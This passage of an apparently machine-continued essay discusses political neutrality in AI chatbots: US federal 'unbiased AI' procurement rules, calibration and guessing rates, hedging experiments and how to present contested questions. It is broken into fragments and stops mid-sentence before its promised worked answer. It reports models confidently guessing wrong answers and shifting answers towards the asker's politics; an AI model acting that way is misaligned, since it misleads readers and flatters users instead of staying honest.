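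The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close House race. They belong to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified. In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The House campaign committee of McCann's party denied involvement.

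ChatGPT's statement about McCann may even have been true. He may have had the most detailed published plan because somebody had built a website to publish it. A model with no preference between the parties could give the same answer, and OpenAI's bias evaluation could not have detected the problem because it excluded search. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so companies can do something to address the problem.

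The politics of an answer doesn't depend only on the politics of its sources. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, which fits its Republican choices. But Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced the sources five models used on the Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times. Someone judging an answer needs to see the sources and what the assistant took from them.

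### The US government's neutrality rules

The American government now requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which set two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Government Executive, 2025). The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them (Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025).

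Because of the word "intentionally", the rule covers a company that instructs its model to favour a party, but apparently not a lean that the model picked up from its training text, which is the kind most slant tests detect. The rule also exempts judgments that users can readily see, which makes it partly a disclosure requirement, much like the labels that Fisher and colleagues propose.

On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), its guidance on applying the order. Agencies must put the principles into every new contract for a language model and look at existing contracts as well. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff its own instructions in May.

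The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. According to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it calls for sellers to provide information about how they built, trained and modified the model, but doesn't ban any model. It exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences, among others.

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that sellers must measure and disclose political bias, and quotes the budget director, Russell Vought, giving "increasing trust" in AI as the administration's reason. There is a good case for this, because a citizen who uses an agency's chatbot can't choose a different agency, and taxpayers of all parties pay for the chatbot. The order also responds to many studies that have found a lean to the left in chatbots'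 answers.

Critics doubt the order's enforcement and motive. Hickok (2026) objects that sellers evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get weak scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a weakness because the choice of test can make GPT look balanced or one-sided. Some Democrats fear that companies will tilt their models to the right to please the government. The order's title supports that worry, because "woke" refers only to left-wing bias. To apply the principles evenly, an agency would have to be as strict with a model that favoured the president as with one that leaned left.

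The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, goes further and argues that researchers who treat a left-wing lean as a fault are working against efforts to make models helpful, honest and harmless. He has a point where the lean consists of accurate statements that one party dislikes. But honesty doesn't require any particular view on how high taxes should be, and a model that consistently favours one side on such questions has gone beyond the facts.

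A government is also an odd judge of neutrality, because it is a party to most political disputes. Federal News Network reports that agencies should apply the principles to models they develop as well as those they buy. The chatbot on America.gov, whose instructions are unpublished, would be a good first case.

### What "neutral" can honestly mean

Someone who quotes an assistant can't honestly say that it has no point of view, but they can explain how they got the answer and how that procedure treats the two sides. For example, they might use matching prompts to ask for the best cases for and against a voter identification law, then post both replies with the prompts and sources. An opponent can repeat the procedure and compare the quality of the replies. This shows only how one model treated the two sides on one day, not which case is better.

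Anyone who calls an answer neutral should also say who the sides are. The Nigerian user who questioned Grok treated three candidates alike but left out the other fifteen on the ballot. Likewise, swapping "Democrat" and "Republican" shows little about how a model treats socialists or libertarians.

A rule can treat both parties equally and still reward the wrong thing. If a chatbot prefers the candidate with the most detailed published plan, anybody who can pay for a Kalamazoo Beacon can take advantage of that preference. A company could add a rule against citing campaign sites that hide who runs them. That rule wouldn't be neutral in the sense that Fisher and colleagues think impossible, because it involves a judgement about which sources are respectable. But the company can publish the rule and apply it to both parties, and people who think it unfair can point to the sites it wrongly excludes.

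## How an assistant should express uncertainty

An answer that treats both parties fairly can still be wrong, so readers also need to know how much to rely on it. An assistant can help them by sounding sure when it is likely to be right and doubtful when it isn't. Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy *calibration*.

Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure of each of 100 claims. If about 90 are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An assistant that says it is 70% sure of each of 100 claims when 99 are true is underconfident by 29 points and casts needless doubt on facts.

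To be useful, an assistant has to be well calibrated and also more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Grok recently judged about as many disputed posts true as false. If those verdicts are roughly right, an assistant that answered "50%" for every post would also be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help readers tell the true posts from the false ones.

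All this applies only to claims that somebody can eventually check. Disagreements over values need a different treatment.

### From the model to the reader

A model's internal confidence, expressed confidence and received confidence can differ a lot. *Internal confidence* is the probability the model gives to an answer, which researchers estimate from the probabilities of the words or from how often the model repeats the answer when asked again. *Expressed confidence* is what the model's wording or numbers convey, and *received confidence* is what the reader takes away.

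The training that turns a model into an assistant can make its internal probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before that training and less well afterwards. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, and found that the ratings tracked how committed a model was to an answer more than whether the answer was correct.

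Hedging words add another source of error. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to a model's internal confidence, using average interpretations of 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". But individual readers differ widely in how they interpret a phrase such as "very confident".

Numbers are ambiguous as well. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans about chatbot answers with confidence labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. So a model with an internal confidence of 60% might write "probably" and leave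 a reader believing that somebody had verified the claim.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Chatbots make factual errors partly because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then after its first stage of training a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many political facts are like this, such as how an obscure state senator voted on an amendment.

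Kalai and colleagues attribute models' failure to say "I don't know" to the way developers score them. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. Even a model whose best answer has only a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score if it guesses (0.01) than if it declines (0). Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

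Their remedy is to subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and tell the model the value of *t* in advance. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

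Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that training on right-or-wrong scores alone can worsen calibration. They added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while the same answer at 50% loses 0.25. The model scores best by stating its true probability of being right. This training improved accuracy and calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar reward and has the model decline to answer whenever its stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

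A wrong guess about who directed a film does little harm, but a false confirmation posted under a video of a missile strike can spread within minutes. A public fact-checking assistant should probably require high confidence before it answers, though setting the threshold too high would make it withhold many correct answers.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guessing rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

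In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the rate for Astra and a rate of 55% for its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol. The figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) can be used to calculate how often three models were wrong overall and how they would score if errors were penalized more heavily.

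| Model | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Published score (an error costs 1 point) | Score if an error cost 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −91 |

Claude gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. The published score, which subtracts one point for each error, ranks Carbon first. A penalty of nine points per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%, would put the more cautious Argon first and Claude far below zero. The last column assumes the models would give the same answers under the harsher penalty, but a model told about it might decline to answer more often. Still, the model that scores best on a quiz may be a poor choice for giving public verdicts.

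Guessing rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the older version of the test. A month later, Argon's rate was 4% on a version without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the older version fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so companies can reduce guessing quickly.

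The test covers factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, and provides little evidence about how models handle very recent news. It also doesn't measure how sure an answer sounded, only whether the model gave one.

### What readers do with hedges

Expressing doubt in the first person seems to work better than expressing it impersonally. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "There is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

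Villavicencio and colleagues tested ways of showing a model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from an OpenAI model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the most uncertain words. Participants could click links or search the web before deciding.

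| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% | No significant change |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% | 32% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73% | 65% | No significant change |

None of the displays reliably changed participants' accuracy. The single score made people a little less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the AI less often. Shading made them agree more. Participants who saw a score for each step clicked links much less often and did fewer searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants could judge the answer from the display and had less need to look elsewhere, but they were no more accurate. Showing uncertainty in detail can apparently reassure people in the same way as a detailed explanation.

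The experiment tested the models' real confidence scores, which are often too high for wrong answers. Better scores might have helped more. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed modest effects on accuracy.

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, a list of sources, or sources with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". These cues slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Some interviewees had expected to mind an error less if the chatbot had warned them, but the experiment suggests that a company gains little lasting trust from such warnings.

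The most encouraging result came from a different kind of task. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from a worker placing puzzle pieces as instructed, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the worker had got it right. With generic messages, they rated right and wrong placements about the same. With detailed messages, they rated right placements 16.8 points higher than wrong ones. With hedged messages the gap was 27.7 points, about as large as when people could see the board. It was only 8.8 points with "self-hedged" messages, which sounded just as unsure but whose doubt was a poor guide to where the errors were.

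Longer answers make uncertainty harder to convey clearly. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that a reader who finds several hedges in a long response still has to work out which ones matter and what to do about them. A user in the middle of an argument may not bother to do this, and someone who sees only a screenshot may not be able to.

### General disclaimers

Companies commonly put a standing notice under the chat window, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar notice on 508 people in Germany. Everyone read a chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. It slightly lowered their rating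 of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. People's existing attitude to chatbots predicted all three ratings far better than the notice did.

About 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had absorbed the information about data sources. Excluding them didn't change the result, so inattention doesn't fully explain it. Greussing and colleagues suspect the notice was too generic. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results support that, since their general warning about bias also had almost no effect, while a warning that ChatGPT favoured the other party had a clear one.

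The sunscreen information was correct, however. A notice that made people distrust it would have done harm, and the experiment can't show whether a notice helps people catch a wrong answer.

In a second experiment with 1,059 people, the same information came from either a chatbot or a scientist. People rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 versus 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and more objective. Greussing and colleagues had predicted the reverse because of the machine heuristic. They collected the data in October 2023 and February 2024, when chatbots were newer to most people, so the ratings may have changed since.

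### When hedging does harm

If an assistant hedges every answer, readers can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges all 100, a reader knows only that any given answer has an 80% chance of being right. If it hedges just 30, including 15 of the 20 wrong answers, the reader knows which answers most need checking, because the hedged ones are right 50% of the time and the others about 93%.

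Readers who repeatedly see the same warning will probably learn to skip it, as they seem to do with standing notices. This is an inference, because these experiments showed people at most a few answers and didn't follow them for months. Indiscriminate doubt also does immediate harm. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

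Vague doubt also helps anyone who wants to attack a settled fact. If an assistant answers a question about the 2020 American election with "no source is perfect, and some questions remain", a user can post those words as an admission that the result is in doubt. None of these experiments tested this, but it is plausible because people readily quote answers without their context.

An assistant should leave out the hedge when the evidence for a claim is overwhelming. For example, it should say "Biden won the 2020 election" without a qualifier, because adding one would express less confidence than the evidence supports.

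First-person wording may help here too. If an assistant writes "There is uncertainty about the result," readers could think that the experts are unsure. "I couldn't find the county's audit" describes only the assistant's own search, so an opponent can quote it only as evidence that the assistant didn't find the audit. Kim and colleagues' experiment supports using first-person wording to reduce reliance on wrong answers, but whether it also helps against misleading quotation is untested.

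### Writing answers that people will crop

Many people will see only the first sentence of an answer, in a screenshot that somebody chose. None of these experiments showed readers a cropped political answer, so advice on how to write for cropping is mostly inferred from other kinds of evidence.

Although this advice is untested, an assistant should state its uncertainty in the same sentence as its verdict. If an answer begins "Yes, this video shows the airport after the strike" and ends two paragraphs later with "details are still emerging", an ordinary crop makes it look like a confident confirmation. A better answer would begin, "As of 3 pm on 14 June, I can't confirm that this video shows the airport, because I haven't found the original upload." Someone could still cut that down to "this video shows the airport", but only by falsifying the quotation.

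The same applies when a claim is accurate but misleading. If a governor boasts of halving the state's debt and the assistant answers "True" followed by an explanation, people may quote only the first word. "The debt halved in 2024 but rose over the governor's whole term" is harder to misuse.

The airport example also includes what is missing. Readers who learn that nobody has found the original upload know what to look for, but they can't act on "this may be inaccurate." Experiments offer some support for being specific. The detailed and hedged messages in the puzzle task helped people recognise errors, and Greussing and colleagues cite earlier work in which specific warnings did better than generic ones, though nobody in those studies was defending a political position.

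The advice to put the date in the answer itself, and the hour during breaking news, is also an inference, but a safe one, because a screenshot can circulate for days after the assistant has corrected itself.

The experiments give little reason to think that percentages improve judgement, although they look exact and most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them to labels. An assistant that uses a percentage should at least say what it refers to, as in "about a 70% chance that the photograph is genuine", and should give one only if its developers have checked its calibration on similar claims. Otherwise people will cite "Grok is 85% sure" as another appeal to authority.

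The case for giving evidence is stronger. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, people said they checked answers mainly by searching online and reading the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. About 52% said they checked to make sure information was accurate before sharing it, although people probably overstate such habits. Warren and colleagues also describe an experiment in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer.

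But the same experiment found that merely showing sources seemed to make an answer more credible, and other studies found that people often don't click on links. Assistants sometimes misrepresent a source or invent one, so an unread link can make an error more believable. The people interviewed liked to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim, which takes less effort to check than following a link.

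A link stops working in a screenshot, so the answer should name its source in or next to the verdict, as in "The electoral commission's final list has 18 candidates." An opponent who sees only that sentence can still look up the list.

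## How an assistant should show that a question is contested

An assistant that says "I am 60% sure abortion is wrong" misdescribes the disagreement, though it sounds careful. A percentage suggests that some evidence is missing and that finding it would move the number towards 0 or 100. This is true of some parts of the abortion debate, such as when a fetus can first feel pain. But two people who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about what we owe a fetus and how that weighs against a woman's control over her own body.

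Nobody can check an assistant's stated probability that abortion is wrong, either, because it can't be compared with outcomes the way rain forecasts can.

A single number also doesn't show how people disagree. If half of a country is certain that abortion is wrong and the other half is certain that it isn't, the average confidence that it's wrong is 50%. The average is also 50% in a country where everybody is undecided, though the politics of the two countries would be very different.

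Some philosophers reasonably apply degrees of confidence to moral claims. A person can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong and become surer after hearing an argument. Anthropic asks Claude to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave. That may be good advice for acting when the right thing to do is unclear, but it doesn't mean that Claude should state its confidence as a number. Someone arguing about abortion can learn from the reasons on each side, but hearing that Claude is 60% against only gives them another opinion to count.

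### Mixed evidence, disputed definitions and differing values

When the evidence is mixed, an assistant should give the range of findings and explain why they differ. For example, a trial in Rialto, California, found a large drop in police use of force when officers wore body cameras, while a much bigger trial in Washington, DC, found no detectable effect. The assistant should mention the size of the two trials and the possibility that cameras work differently in departments with different rules, because saying only that studies disagree is accurate but unhelpful. It can make sense to give a probability here, because further trials could show that it was wrong.

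More research does not settle a dispute over definitions. In the summer of 2022, official figures showed that American output had shrunk for two quarters in a row. Republicans called this a recession, using a common rule of thumb. The White House disagreed because the committee of economists that dates American recessions also looks at jobs and incomes and had not declared one. Both sides had the same figures. An assistant could have given the figures and said in one sentence whether they meant a recession under each definition, without choosing between the definitions.

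Words such as "genocide" and "terrorism" are harder because people argue over them for the condemnation they carry. An assistant can still explain what a legal definition requires and whether a court has ruled. It should also explain how some people use the word more broadly.

Where values differ, the assistant should name the values in terms that each side accepts. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. An answer fails this test if it says that opponents of abortion want to control women, or that supporters of abortion rights don't care about babies, because the people described would not accept those descriptions. Treating the other side politely does not make up for this.

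Most political questions combine several of these problems. An assistant that can't separate them may treat a factual question as a matter of taste, for example by writing that people hold "different perspectives" on whether vaccines cause autism.

### Ways to respond

The Model Spec, the rules that OpenAI (2025) publishes for its models, includes the sample question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" An assistant could decline to answer, describe the main views, attribute claims to named people and organisations, give its own answer with reasons, or answer only the factual part of the question.

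If an assistant declines to answer, nobody can quote it as having ruled on the question. Declining is also a sensible reply to a user who demands to know whom to vote for. OpenAI objects that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the accepted story. That is a good argument against refusing to discuss tax policy, but a weaker one against refusing to pick a side after a full discussion. It is also hard to refuse consistently, as the America.gov chatbot showed. Outright refusals are now fairly rare. In Anthropic's 2025 test on political requests, they ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

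OpenAI prefers to lay out the main views, so that users meet arguments they may not know and make up their own minds. Its sample answer on taxes gives a paragraph to each side and then mentions the values involved. The answer is decent but not quite even. The assistant says in its own voice that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" and that governments can use the money to improve people's lives, but it says only that opponents "suggest" higher taxes could damage investment and growth. It also gives no figures or sources, so a reader can't tell whether rich people leaving the country is a serious risk or a talking point.

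Naming who holds each view would help with this. Readers can look up a claim such as "The finance ministry expects the tax to raise £2 billion", and a screenshot of the sentence still shows whose estimate it is. But the assistant has to choose its sources fairly. If it quotes a careful economist for one side and an angry talk-show host for the other, the answer will be slanted even if every quotation is accurate. Attribution can also make a fact look like an opinion, as in "according to NASA, the Earth is round".

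When the evidence settles a question, the most useful reply is a verdict with reasons. On a disputed question of values, an assistant should give the reasons without a verdict. Some people could argue that an assistant trained on centuries of writing about taxation ought to share its conclusion, as a newspaper columnist does, and let readers judge the reasons. They could cite Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, in which the reasons accounted for most of the persuasion. However, readers can choose among hundreds of columnists, while a handful of assistants answer everyone.

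An assistant need not treat a moral question as contested when nearly everyone agrees on the answer. Hardly anyone would want it to present the best case for both sides of slavery, for example. OpenAI tells its models to take no stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor argues that an assistant should explicitly separate factual claims from value judgements instead of vaguely presenting both sides. If asked about a proposed tax, the assistant could report how much similar taxes have raised and how many people moved away to avoid them. It could then explain that people also disagree about how much inequality matters and how strong a claim people have to what they earn.

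Splitting facts from values has a weakness, because somebody still has to choose which facts to include. An answer that covers revenue but leaves out emigration helps one side even if it keeps facts and values apart. Splitting is still the best default for most political questions, since it lets the assistant be firm about what the evidence shows without ruling on the rest. The assistant can attribute claims in the factual part and briefly list views on everything else.

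### The companies' rules

OpenAI wants its models to give each significant view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, because many people hold beliefs with little evidence behind them, such as the economic beliefs that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. For factual questions, OpenAI tells models to resolve the conflict by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, models often can't rank the views by evidence, so popularity is likely to count for more, and an unpopular position with good arguments may get only a sentence.

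Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus", to prefer neutral terms, and to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. The first of these requires deciding whose consensus counts. Scientists broadly agree that the genetically modified foods on sale are safe to eat, while the public is divided. Expert agreement is the better guide for a factual question like that, but experts have no similar authority over whether shops should have to label such food.

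xAI's instructions from July 2025 were more concerned with where Grok looks for information. On controversial questions, Grok was to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*. But xAI also told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, so Grok had to collect every side's sources and distrust one group of them in advance. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models to rely particularly on views that reliable sources support. Google's Gemini comes close to OpenAI's approach in practice, judging by the Washington Post's test.

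Businesses that build products on these models can change the rules. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard. Anthropic also lets businesses turn off balanced answers, for instance in an app for debate practice. "I asked an AI" is a poor citation because a business may have told the app to argue for one side.

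The models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models, found that the best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, though GPT-4.1 did less well at avoiding political manipulation. In OpenAI's own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That test had 596 prompts for 225 rules, fewer than three each, so it can't show how well a model handles contested questions in particular. The prompts were also everyday ones, without the tricks and pressure common in political threads.

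Anthropic's 2025 test results matter more for someone who sees only one answer. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well at treating opposite requests alike, but only 46% and 35% of their responses, respectively, acknowledged an opposing view. A model can get such scores by writing a good one-sided essay for whoever asks. Many of the test's prompts asked for persuasive writing, so this is often what the user wanted. But the essays are fair only as a pair, and a person who posts a screenshot usually posts just one of them.

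### What readers see as balanced

When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw less slant in them.

Changing a few words may not be enough, though. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, 179 American Republicans read ten opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. Each headline appeared at random either in its original form or in a version where an AI model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder words made no difference to how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or to how willing people were to consider the point of view. In the other experiment, the AI changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives rated the reframed headlines as more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them, and there was no backlash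 among liberals.

The study used news headlines, so the results may not carry over to chatbot answers. The results suggest that a rule about neutral terminology, like Anthropic's, does little to build trust if the answer still presents the issue from one side. Feroz and Kunst also asked six AI models to simulate the readers, and all six wrongly predicted that the milder words would work. A company that tests its answers on simulated conservatives may therefore think it has solved a problem that real conservatives still notice.

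*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports a more worrying result. Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and her colleagues built a chatbot, Infobot, that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four supported climate action, and four argued against it or treated climate change as a hoax. Users picked headlines and read short summaries.

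The first study compared 93 people with low belief in conspiracy theories to 84 with high belief. The high-belief group trusted Infobot more and was more willing to use such a tool again. Both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but the high-belief group spent less time reading the mainstream ones than the alternative ones. The two groups didn't differ much on whether humans are warming the planet, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people chosen for their beliefs about climate change. Again, those who believed in a conspiracy trusted the chatbot more.

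Dubey suspects that the believers trusted Infobot because it put their views on an equal footing with mainstream science. That is plausible, but neither study compared Infobot with a one-sided chatbot. People who distrust journalists may like any chatbot better than a newspaper, whatever it shows them. The second study had only 23 climate conspiracy believers, and everyone in both studies used Infobot just once. Trust in a news tool is also a poor measure of success if people use it mainly to read what they already believe.

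### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Dubey herself warns that Infobot risked doing this. Reviews of the research have found that at least 97% of climate papers that take a position agree that humans are causing the warming. A proportional set of eight headlines would have included none that called the warming a hoax.

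Infobot's alternative headlines also combined factual claims with political ones. "Climate change is a hoax" is false. "This government should not spend more on cutting emissions" is a political position, and someone who accepts all of the science can hold it because they would rather spend the money on hospitals or on adapting to a warmer climate. An assistant that treats these claims separately can state the science plainly and still present the arguments against more spending on emissions cuts fairly.

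The usual reply to false balance is that balance should follow the evidence. An assistant that does this could lose some of the trust that Infobot won, and then might lose the people who most need accurate information. But the AI in Costello and colleagues' experiments reached conspiracy believers without flattering them. An assistant can take a person's reasons seriously without pretending they are as strong as those on the other side.

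A harder objection is that whoever judges the evidence may do so too early. In 2020 many news outlets treated the idea that Covid had escaped from a laboratory as a debunked conspiracy theory. American intelligence agencies later disagreed about it, mostly with low confidence. An assistant that had followed the apparent consensus in 2020 would have dismissed a question that was still open. An assistant should therefore report what a consensus is based on as well as the consensus itself. For climate change, that is decades of measurements by many independent groups, while for the origin of Covid in 2020 it was a small amount of early evidence and some experts' opinions.

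### When other people are reading

OpenAI's sample answer on affirmative action gives a sentence to each side and ends by asking for the user's view. That works well in a private chat. In a public thread, the person who tagged the assistant may want something to use against an opponent, and most readers didn't ask the question. The assistant can't reliably tell a sincere question from a hostile one, but it doesn't have to if it writes for an undecided reader, because that answer will serve a sincere asker and be of limited use to a hostile one.

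The answer should restate the question it addresses. Murphy (2025) complains in a blog post about Grok that people who post its controversial answers rarely show the prompts. A reply that begins "On whether the governor kept his promise about the sales tax" is much harder to present as a judgment of his whole career.

Some questions assume a verdict, such as "Why did the governor betray working people?" If an assistant starts listing reasons, it has accepted the charge. Scolding the user for bias would start a second argument. The assistant could instead write, "The governor broke his March promise not to raise the sales tax when he raised it in June. He cited a budget shortfall, and whether this was a betrayal depends on whether you accept that reason." This answer identifies "betrayal" as the loaded word and gives both sides the facts they need.

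Anthropic has trained Claude on the idea that it shouldn't push people to challenge their own perspectives. An assistant can follow this and still correct the premise, as long as it doesn't comment on the user's character. It should also ignore minor issues. If it corrects every slightly partisan word, readers will feel lectured and miss the corrections that matter.

An assistant should give substantially the same answer whoever asks. OpenAI illustrates its fairness rule with a mathematical proof that must get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. On a contested political question, a conservative and a progressive should get the same facts and the same list of views, though the assistant can explain more to someone new to the subject. Current models often shift their answers towards the politics of the person asking.

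Users also try to force a choice. In OpenAI's sample response to someone who insists on a side, the assistant jokingly flips "an imaginary coin" and lands on "YES". The joke is clear in a private chat, but in a thread a user can post a screenshot that ends with the capitalized verdict, so a plain "I won't pick a side on this" would be safer.

An assistant's opinion should not count as a vote, because the assistant doesn't pay the tax or live under the law being debated. A thousand people who quote the same assistant are also citing only one source. OpenAI wants its models, when pressed to choose, to remind users that the answer doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's views. This reminder protects OpenAI more than it helps the reader. It would be more useful to write "the studies don't show how to weigh these aims" beside the aims, especially since general disclaimers seem to have little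 effect.

This advice about threads is untested too. Researchers could test it by showing bystanders the same quarrel with different versions of the assistant's answer, some complete and some cropped, and asking which side the assistant took. If most people who saw a cropped answer thought it backed whoever posted it, the wording would have failed, even if the full text was balanced.

### A worked answer

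Suppose someone in an American thread tags an assistant and asks, "Did immigration lower wages, and should it be cut?" A poor answer might look like this:

> Immigration is a complex and hotly debated topic. Some studies find that it lowers wages, while others find no effect. Supporters point to economic growth and diversity, while critics worry about jobs and crime. On balance, I'm about 60% confident that immigration should be reduced somewhat, but everyone is entitled to their own opinion.

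A better one would be:

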